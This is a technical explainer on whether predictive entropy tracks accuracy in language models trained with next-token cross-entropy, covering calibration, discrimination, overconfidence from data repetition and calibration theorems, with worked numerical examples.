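# Predictive entropy as a proxy for accuracy in language models trained with next-token cross-entropy

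## Entropy, cross-entropy and what counts as a correct prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Predictive entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and it increases as the probability is divided more evenly among the options. Language models tend to be right more often when their entropy is low. This makes entropy a convenient proxy for accuracy, because it takes little computation and needs no answer key. There are exceptions, since a model can put almost all its probability on a false answer.

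Some systems already withhold an answer when entropy is high. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that stop a model's step-by-step reasoning once entropy levels off or drops below a threshold. Related methods use a model's confidence to choose among several sampled answers, and some training schemes reward a model for lowering its own entropy, without using labels. Some of these uses are more reliable than others. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, a system using entropy had to withhold nearly every answer to bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15%. Adding a probe that predicts correctness helped.

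### From text to a distribution

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To write text, the system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again.

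A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token of a very large corpus. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, optimisation towards people's preferences, or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise a reward instead of predicting the next token of a corpus, so it can change any link between entropy and accuracy that the base model had.

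### Surprisal, entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". The table adds two columns to their numbers. The first is surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of a token's probability, measured in nats. The last column multiplies surprisal by probability.

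| Next token | Logit | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.20 |

The entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, is the sum of the last column, 1.21 nats. It is the average surprisal, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Four equally likely words would give the maximum, ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

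Entropies in practice are mostly much smaller. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a coin flip (0.69). People outside the laboratories often have to estimate entropy, because commercial interfaces do not expose the whole distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) combines the missing probability into one "other" entry, which probably gives a slight underestimate.

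Cross-entropy brings in the text. If the next word in the training text is "all", the model's loss at that position is the surprisal of "all", 0.82 nats; if the next word is "that", the loss is 2.53. The entropy is 1.21 in both cases. Averaging these losses over a text gives the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training drives down. (Formally the target is a one-hot label, with probability 1 on the observed token and 0 elsewhere, so every other term drops out.)

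Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Suppose the text runs "all the", and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all". The losses on the two tokens are 0.82 and 0.26, their average is 0.54, and the perplexity is 1.72, as if the model were choosing among 1.72 equally likely tokens at each step. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes perplexity, which normally depends on the actual next tokens, from predictive entropy, which depends only on the model's distribution.

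Predictive entropy also differs from data entropy, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would face because the same context can continue in several ways. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, split a model's expected cross-entropy into the data entropy plus an excess, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution lies from that of human writers. Their example is a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader has no doubt who "they" are, so the data entropy of the answer is zero. A model split evenly between the two groups has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it excess. For a text that reports the result of a fair coin toss, a perfect model would also have an entropy and an expected loss of 0.69 nats, but no excess. Predictive entropy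 is the same in both cases, although only the first model lacks knowledge. Arora and Goyal add that determining how much of a loss is excess requires human judgement and cannot be done from the corpus alone.

### Two meanings of "correct"

Computing entropy requires only the model's output, while measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare it with. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues stress that there is no a priori reason for the two to agree. For example, if a model first assigns 50% probability each to a right and a wrong answer, then shifts to 10% for the right one and 90% for the wrong one, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats even though the right answer has become five times less likely.

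Changing the temperature, a constant that divides all logits before the softmax, also changes entropy but leaves the top choice the same, so a system that always prints its top choice makes the same mistakes at every temperature. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all", the top choice, from 0.44 to 0.95 and lowers entropy from 1.21 to 0.19 nats. A temperature of 10 raises entropy to 1.38 nats, almost the maximum. If entropy tracks accuracy, it must be because of how training shapes the distribution.

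"Accuracy" has two meanings in this literature. In one, a prediction is correct when it matches the token that came next in some text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token of web pages and got 29% right, while GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, got 56%. Many of GPT-3's misses would no doubt have read well. This kind of accuracy falls as entropy rises. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested the model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on text from competition mathematics. The model's top token matched the text 41.6% of the time at positions where its entropy exceeded 0.5, 29.5% where it exceeded 1.0, and 20.4% where it exceeded 1.5.

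In the other meaning, an answer is correct when it is true or solves the task. Users mostly care about this meaning, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the training algorithm cannot enforce it. When most writers get a fact right, the two meanings agree. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of questions chosen so that the two meanings differ. It targets "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely under the training text. As models learn their training text better, multiplication errors should become rarer, but imitative falsehoods should become more common. When a model gives one of these false answers with low entropy, its prediction is consistent with its training objective.

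In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. The score was the share of probability on the correct solution, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59.0% on the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the length of the completions. The models favoured correct solutions only when the errors had no pattern to learn. The models were small and the data artificial, but the result gives a reason to expect confident errors wherever a mistake is systematic.

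### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its top choice. It can be judged on two different properties, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is correct, so that 70% of predictions made at 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

Take ten yes-or-no questions on which two systems give identical answers, seven right and three wrong.

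| | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| System B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the three errors. System B is very badly calibrated, since anyone who trusted its numbers would expect fewer than one error in ten, but it ranks its answers perfectly. Their entropy is 0.06 nats when the system is right and 0.20 nats when it is wrong, so a cut-off at 0.1 nats catches every mistake.

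AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The bet wins on every pair for System B and ties on every pair for System A. If one of System B's wrong answers had higher confidence than two of its right ones, the bet would win on 19 of 21 pairs, an AUROC of 0.90. The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. With all ten predictions in one bin, System B's error is 0.28.

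Even specialists conflate calibration and discrimination. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, prefer the one whose errors come with a warning, and credit the warning to calibration. But by their own definition, a model with this accuracy that assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives no warning of its errors, because that requires discrimination. Their argument that AUROC is less useful for deployment is stronger, because AUROC ignores whether confidence matches accuracy, and someone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs a confidence value that does.

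Discrimination is the natural test for entropy itself. An entropy of 0.2 nats is not a probability of being right, and it would have to be converted into one before anyone could check its calibration. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) makes a similar point about scores taken from token probabilities, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the scales of its confidence signals are unreliable. A difference in average entropy between correct and incorrect outputs does not guarantee good discrimination. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), programs by the model OpenCoder that failed their tests had slightly higher entropy on average than those that passed, but the two groups overlapped so heavily that entropy could not reliably identify the failures.

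### Between questions, between answers, between models

Most AUROC figures compare answers to different questions, so they measure how well a score identifies which answers to send to a human checker, not how well it identifies which of several answers to the same question to keep. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy ones and 0.05 on the hard ones. The model is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUROC across all answers is 0.95. But the score can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both have the same confidence.

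Their experiments support this. They had nine models answer each question several times and took a vote, weighting each answer by the model's confidence in it. Of the four confidence measures they tried, the model's own rating of its answer as 0 or 1 had the lowest calibration error (0.005, after rescaling). But it ranked the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in only 52.2% of pairs, and it cut the number of samples needed by 10%. The probability the model gave to the rating "1" had six times the calibration error, but it ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly and cut the samples needed by 46%.

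Wang and colleagues emphasise that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token drawn from it. When the answer is a single token, all the candidates come from the same distribution and have the same entropy, so entropy cannot help choose between them. It can compare answers only when each follows its own reasoning, because each answer then has its own distributions.

Researchers usually compare models by cross-entropy. On passages from the training split of the Pile, a large text corpus, Shlegeris and colleagues measured perplexities of 22.8, 12.9 and 9.6 for models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters. Accuracy rose as loss fell, with the models guessing 48.1%, 54.5% and 57.9% of tokens correctly. Jurafsky and Martin caution that such comparisons work best between models that split text into tokens in the same way, and Arora and Goyal note that two models with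 equal cross-entropy can still differ somewhat on language tasks. These findings don't justify ranking models by predictive entropy, which is calculated without checking predictions against a text. In the four-word example, lowering the temperature removed more than four fifths of the entropy and added no correct guesses.

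## What cross-entropy training does to the output distribution

At each position in the training text exactly one token came next, so every label is one-hot and has zero entropy. The usual explanation for the link between entropy and accuracy is that training pulls the model's outputs towards these labels, so output entropy falls as the model learns. This is correct for a single training example and for a model that has memorised its training text, but not for a context that has several continuations.

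### The one-hot argument

Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted distribution minus the one-hot label. The loss on one example is −z_t + ln Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit of token k and t is the token that came next. Its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − 1 if k = t and p_k otherwise, where p_k is the predicted probability of token k.

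The table applies this to the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin. It shows one step of size 1 taken directly on the logits, first when the next word is "all" and then when it is "that". (In a real network the step changes the weights, which all contexts share.)

| Word | Probability before | Gradient if "all" comes next | Probability after | Gradient if "that" comes next | Probability after |
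|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.56 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.92 | 0.24 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.21 | | 1.02 | | 1.35 |

A single training step towards a one-hot label can increase the entropy of the output distribution. In this example, entropy falls when the next word is "all" but rises when it is "that", because the step then moves probability from the most likely words to the least likely one.

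If "all" always came next, the steps would never end. With two candidate tokens, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the lead of the correct logit over the other. The loss is 0.13 nats at a lead of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and it reaches zero only at an infinite lead. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that an infinite lead would require infinitely large weights, so training with cross-entropy tends to keep enlarging them.

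### Contexts with several continuations

In text, the same words can recur with different continuations, whereas each picture in a typical image dataset has one label. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", where the next word might be "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". The one-hot label therefore differs between occurrences, and training minimises the average loss over all of them.

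Suppose a context occurs ten times in the training text, followed by token A seven times and token B three times. If the model gives A a probability of q and B the rest, the average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. At that point the gradients cancel, because each of the seven As pushes A's logit up by 0.3 and each of the three Bs pushes it down by 0.7, for a total of 2.1 in each direction.

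| Probability on A | Entropy (nats) | Average loss (nats) | Accuracy of the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.632 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.765 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 1.389 | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 70% |

Suppose a context appears ten times in the training data, followed seven times by A and three times by B. The lowest possible average loss is 0.611 nats, the entropy of this data, and the model reaches it by giving A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. A one-hot output for A would have zero loss on the seven As but infinite loss on the three Bs. Raising A's probability above 0.7 lowers the model's entropy but doesn't make its top prediction correct more often.

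The same holds for any number of tokens. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states that, for every context that occurs in the corpus, only the true conditional distribution minimises expected cross-entropy. A loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probabilities is called a proper loss, and a model that reaches this minimum is also calibrated. The result depends on the logarithm. If the labels were the same but the loss were 1 minus the probability of the observed token, the average loss in the example would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the best output would put all the probability on A.

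Thrampoulidis worked out when training can reach the data entropy. The analysis covers a linear model, in which the vector representing each context stays fixed and training changes only the matrix that turns these vectors into logits. Two conditions have to hold:

- **Compatibility.** Some matrix gives the right differences between the logits of the tokens that do follow each context. In the example, A's logit must exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.
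- **Separability.** Some matrix gives equal logits to all the tokens that follow a context, and puts them at least 1 above the logit of every token that never follows it.

Adding larger multiples of the separating matrix to the compatible matrix drives the probability of the absent tokens towards zero and the loss towards the data entropy. Both matrices exist if the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts.

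Gradient descent then enlarges the weights without limit, because the absent tokens never reach a probability of zero. But the difference between the logits of A and B settles at 0.85, so the entropy settles at 0.611 nats. Growing logits therefore don't imply one-hot outputs, though they can account for most of the fall in entropy. A model that starts with its probability spread evenly over 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 10.8 nats. Ruling out every token except A and B removes 10.1 nats, and learning that A is more common than B removes another 0.08.

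*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to context vectors that change during training, and tested it on a small transformer. The training set, taken from simplified children's stories, had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 3,050 contexts, of which about 400 were distinct. The loss came within roughly 0.0001 nats of the data entropy. As predicted, the logits had one part that encoded how often each token followed each context, and a second, growing part that depended only on which tokens ever followed that context. So a transformer trained for a very long time on one-hot labels can learn frequencies instead of collapsing to one-hot outputs, provided its contexts recur.

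### Contexts that occur once

In that training set each distinct context occurred seven or eight times on average. In ordinary training text a context can be thousands of tokens long, and outside duplicated documents one that long almost never occurs twice. Even much shorter contexts often occur only once. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) calculated the entropy of the next token given the one, two or three tokens before it in a two-million-token sample of Korean web text. Converted to nats, the results were 4.3, 1.3 and 0.35. Yet when they trained a transformer on Korean web text, its loss on new text never fell much below 4.9 nats. Shin and Kim attribute the low three-token figure to sparse data. Many three-token contexts occur only once in the sample, and a context with one recorded continuation has an entropy of zero.

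The one-hot argument is correct for these contexts. Suppose the ten occurrences of the A-or-B context come at the end of ten long documents. A model with enough capacity can recognise each document from its earlier text and give the observed token a probability near 1, so its training loss approaches zero. If it then predicts the next token in an eleventh document as it would for one of the ten picked at random, it will be wrong 42% of the time with almost no entropy. Always choosing A would be wrong only 30% of the time.

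Limited capacity makes this harder. Saunshi and colleagues show that a model with fixed word vectors is only guaranteed to match the true distribution in as many directions as its context vectors have dimensions, which is usually far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A web-scale corpus also has far too many distinct contexts to meet Thrampoulidis's sufficient condition of more dimensions than distinct contexts, although a deeper network can make up for missing dimensions with its other parameters. A network that can't store every document has to give similar outputs for similar contexts. If it can't distinguish the ten documents, its best output is again 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, as though a single context had occurred ten times. Giving similar outputs for similar contexts is also how it generalises to new text.

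The number of passes over the data probably matters more. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that most language-model pretraining assumes a single pass over a large corpus. In a single pass, the model predicts each token before training on it, so the training loss also measures performance on new text. Overconfidence therefore raises the loss as much in training as it would in use, and memorising a document doesn't reduce the loss if the document never appears again.

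Shin and Kim isolated the effect of repetition by using text from a Markov source, a random process in which each token depends only on the one before it. This let them calculate the data entropy exactly, and for one source it was 5.02 nats. They trained the same transformer with the same settings on two amounts of text from that source. When it saw 140 million tokens roughly once, its loss on new text was 5.09 nats, almost the minimum. When it saw 2 million tokens about 65 times, its loss was 0.30 nats on the training text and 10.02 on new text, higher than the 6.93 it would have had from guessing evenly among the source's 1,024 tokens.

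The second model had still learned much about the source. When Shin and Kim averaged its predictions over all the new positions that had the same preceding token, the average had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.56 nats from the true distribution. Its individual predictions must have been much more concentrated than this average, and usually on the wrong token. Since both runs used the same labels and loss function, repetition must have caused the overconfidence. However, the source was artificial, and 65 passes is far more than most models make over their pretraining data.

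Fewer passes do less harm on real text, as several experiments show:

- In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), loss on held-out text fell throughout training when the data repeated 4 times. With 128 repetitions, the runs that relied mostly on next-token prediction overfitted.
- Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the turning point sooner.
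- In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the turning point came at pass 16 of 100.
- Shin and Kim's model of Korean web text turned after 4.4 passes, and its held-out loss rose from 4.9 to 7.4 nats by the end of about 22.

Yang and colleagues also found that averaging the logits of independently trained models reduced the late rise in loss. For the same training compute, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model twice as wide. Averaging removes errors that the models don't share, so part of the damage from repetition must be specific to each training run.

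### Confidence after training accuracy saturates

Image classifiers gave early evidence of what happens when a network keeps training after it gets its training examples right. They often train on the same images hundreds of times, and each image has only one label, so the one-hot argument applies to them directly. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%.

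Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer network for 350 passes over CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, and measured entropy separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Entropy on test images fell throughout training for both groups. The average test loss rose after pass 150, entirely because of the misclassified images. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to growth in the network's weights. To counter it, they tried focal loss, which reduces the contribution of examples that the network already predicts well. Late in training, the networks with focal loss had smaller final-layer weights and slightly higher entropy on misclassified images than those trained with cross-entropy.

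*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) provides a mathematical counterpart for a simple classifier with more parameters than the data can determine. The classifier is calibrated if training stops early. If training continues to its limit, calibration is poor and the expected loss is unbounded, although accuracy can still approach the best possible.

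Like Guo and colleagues' classifier, language models trained on repeated data can get better at choosing answers while their probabilities get worse. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional next-token model with one billion parameters for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions, its loss eventually rose on both the correct and the incorrect options, but the gap between them kept widening. Ni and colleagues suggest that the model became overconfident on some stretches of text.

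In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the change in entropy directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, for 20 passes over 2,000 short extracts of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero. They then tested it on unseen text from Wikipedia, the BBC and fiction. The table converts their entropies, 3.47 before fine-tuning and 1.46 after, from bits. I inferred that unit because, if the figures were in nats, the original model's entropy would be far above its loss, which would be strange for a base model.

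| On unseen text | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.1 | 103 |
| Cross-entropy loss (nats) | 2.57 | 4.63 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 2.41 | 1.01 |
| Average probability of the top token | 48% | 74% |

If a model predicted the true distribution, its entropy would equal its expected loss. The original model's entropy was close to its loss, but after fine-tuning, the loss was more than four times the entropy. In one test sentence about press coverage of Manchester City, after the word "Manchester", the original model gave "United" a probability of 42% and "City" 21%. The fine-tuned model gave them 93% and 2%, although neither "Manchester" nor "United" appeared in the fine-tuning data.

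Although the fine-tuned model was worse in some respects, its longer continuations improved when it always chose the top token. Readers judged them at least as good as the human original 43% of the time, compared with 26% before fine-tuning. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Temperature* that lowering the temperature to reach the same entropy did not reproduce the gain in diversity, because fine-tuning also changes the ranking of tokens.

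Accuracy can also rise while entropy falls and the model predicts held-out text less well. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on worked solutions. With more passes over the data, the training loss approached zero, while on held-out solutions the loss rose and entropy fell. Yet 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave an average accuracy of 39% on mathematics and science questions, compared with 17% for one pass over 51,200 examples. Much of the gain may have come from the model finishing more of its responses, since the share that reached an end rose from 24% to 89%. More repetition was not always better. With the same total number of updates, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 29% after 8 passes and 12% after 128.

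### Why entropy falls more where the model is right

The one-hot argument explains why entropy falls during training, but not why it falls further on correct predictions than on incorrect ones. If entropy fell equally on both, it would carry no information about accuracy.

Entropy can track accuracy only if contexts differ in how predictable they are. Suppose that one context has the same continuation 99% of the time and another is split evenly between two. A model that has learned both distributions has an entropy of 0.056 nats on the first, where its top choice is right 99% of the time, and 0.693 nats on the second, where its top choice is right 50% of the time. But if every context had a 70–30 split, the model would have an entropy of 0.611 nats everywhere, and entropy could not help find the 30% of predictions that were wrong.

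Training must also penalise confident errors heavily, so that the model doesn't become equally confident in every context. Under cross-entropy, the loss is 0.7 nats if the observed token had a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it had 0.01. With two possible tokens, raising the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.68 nats when that token comes next and raises it by 3.9 nats when the other does. This therefore lowers the average loss only if the more probable token comes next more than 85% of the time. The gradient with respect to that token's logit is close to zero after a confident correct prediction, but after a confident error it is close to its maximum of 1, and the resulting update lowers the logit.

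Cross-entropy training corrects overconfidence only when the model makes errors on its training text. A model that has memorised the text makes hardly any, so further training does little to reduce its confidence, even if many of its predictions on new text are wrong.

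## Why low entropy implies few errors in a calibrated model

Low entropy provably limits how often a calibrated model can be wrong. Linking low entropy to few errors in a trained model also relies on the claim that a model with a low loss tends to be calibrated, which is partly a conjecture.

### How much a low loss guarantees

With p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's, Arora and Goyal's split of the expected cross-entropy into data entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

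−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The last term, the KL divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. In the earlier A-or-B example, a model that gives A a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.765 nats, of which 0.611 comes from the data entropy and 0.154 from the KL divergence. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the same split for whole texts.

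By Pinsker's inequality, the probability the model gives to any set of tokens differs from the true probability by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions in nats. A divergence of 0.005 nats would limit the error to 5 percentage points, and a model that accurate would be close to calibrated.

Real models are probably not that accurate. In the comparison by Shlegeris and colleagues, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss was about 0.30 nats higher than the 6-billion-parameter model's. The larger model's loss should be at least the data entropy, so the smaller model's divergence was probably at least 0.30 nats. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality does not rule out errors as large as 38 percentage points.

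Calibration doesn't require a small divergence. Suppose a model gives its top choice a probability of 0.7 in every context, but the top choice is right 90% of the time in half of the contexts and 50% of the time in the other half. The model is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 70% of the time overall, but its average divergence is 0.10 nats. All of this excess loss comes from assigning the same probability in both kinds of context. Miscalibration adds a different kind of excess loss, which is much easier to remove.

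### Adjustments that training should already have found

Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A simple rule would improve it without identifying which predictions are wrong. The rule lowers every 70% confidence to 60% and shares the difference among the other options in proportion to their probabilities. For these predictions, the part of the loss that depends on whether the top choice is right falls from 0.696 to 0.673 nats.

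Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, built a theory on this observation. A predictor is locally optimal, in their sense, if no rule that changes only its output probabilities can lower its expected loss. For predictions with two possible outcomes and any strictly proper loss (one that only the true probability minimises), they prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally optimal. The proof is short:

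- If the predictor is calibrated, an event to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happens 70% of the time. The expected loss is then lowest at 0.7, so no rule can improve on it.
- If the predictor is not calibrated, a rule that replaces each stated probability with the actual frequency lowers the loss.

A model can therefore be calibrated while its loss is far from the minimum. The model that gave 0.7 in every context could greatly reduce its loss by distinguishing between contexts, but no adjustment based only on its stated probability would reduce it.

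Some of the rules in this proof are unrealistic, such as one that changes a confidence of 0.700 but leaves 0.701 unchanged. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a second version for smooth rules. For cross-entropy, a rule may shift the logit by up to 4 in either direction, as long as the shift varies gradually with the logit. If the best such rule would lower the cross-entropy by G nats, the predictor's smooth calibration error is at most √(G/2). Smooth calibration error is similar to expected calibration error but doesn't sort predictions into bins. If every prediction has 70% confidence and 60% of them are right, the calibration error is 0.10 and G is 0.0226, so the bound is 0.106.

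Neither theorem shows that training makes G small, and sometimes G stays large. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, which computes one logit as a linear function of its input. One class has inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can produce only a smooth S-shaped curve, so it is badly miscalibrated even at its lowest possible loss. Reshaping the curve would reduce the loss, but the model can't represent the result.

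A deep network can represent such rules with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a network will be calibrated if training minimizes the sum of loss and a penalty on complexity, provided that the adjusted versions of each network are also available and are only slightly more complex. If the trained network were miscalibrated, an adjusted version would have a lower total. They conjecture that ordinary gradient descent behaves this way, but this is unproved, and they describe the conjecture as speculative.

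The loss must be low on new text as well as on the training text. Błasiok and colleagues suggest this is why large models trained on massive datasets are better calibrated than older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add that language-model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate improves.

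*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives a simpler version of the argument. Take all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Let a be their total probability under the model and b their total frequency in the training distribution. Suppose the model's probabilities for these responses are multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to s, at s = 1, is a − b. If a is greater than b, reducing s slightly lowers the loss. A model at a local minimum that can represent this change must therefore have a equal to b. This is only a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold.

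A similar calculation shows that raising the temperature slightly above 1 lowers the average loss if the loss exceeds the average entropy, and increases it if the loss is smaller. At the best temperature, the average loss and entropy are equal. In the A-or-B example, this happens when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. At 0.9, the entropy is well below the loss, so a higher temperature would lower the loss. Braverman and colleagues prove the equivalent result for whole texts, although their exact method is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible text. Every calibrated model satisfies this equality, but a miscalibrated model can satisfy it too, because it holds only on average.

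### From tokens to whole answers

A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so its first-token distribution reflects uncertainty about wording as well as the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning. They sample 50 answers to each question, reduce each to a short form, merge the equivalent ones and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is correct.

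Nakkiran and colleagues extend the equivalence theorem to these groups. The rule now multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the group's total probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A model is perfectly calibrated in its confidence exactly when no rule of this kind lowers its expected loss. The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers. Its loss is the one that next-token training minimises, because the loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a small possible reduction in loss implies a small calibration error and vice versa.

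Multiplying a group's odds by 0.643 lowers its total probability from 0.7 to 0.6. If the group contains the correct answer 60% of the time, this reduces the expected cross-entropy by 0.023 nats per answer, or about 0.002 nats per token for a ten-token answer.

The model has to make this change through its next-token probabilities. The table shows an invented case in which an answer can start with one of three tokens.

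| First token | Probability before | Chance that the answer is Paris | Probability after | Chance that the answer is Paris, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| It | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Total for Paris | 0.70 | | 0.60 | |

Nakkiran and colleagues derive a formula for this that multiplies each token's probability by 1 + (c − 1)g and then rescales the results. Here c is the factor for the group, and g is the chance that the answer will fall in the group if the answer continues with that token. Most answers that start with "It" name Paris, but the probability of "It" still rises slightly because the share that name Paris is below the overall 70%.

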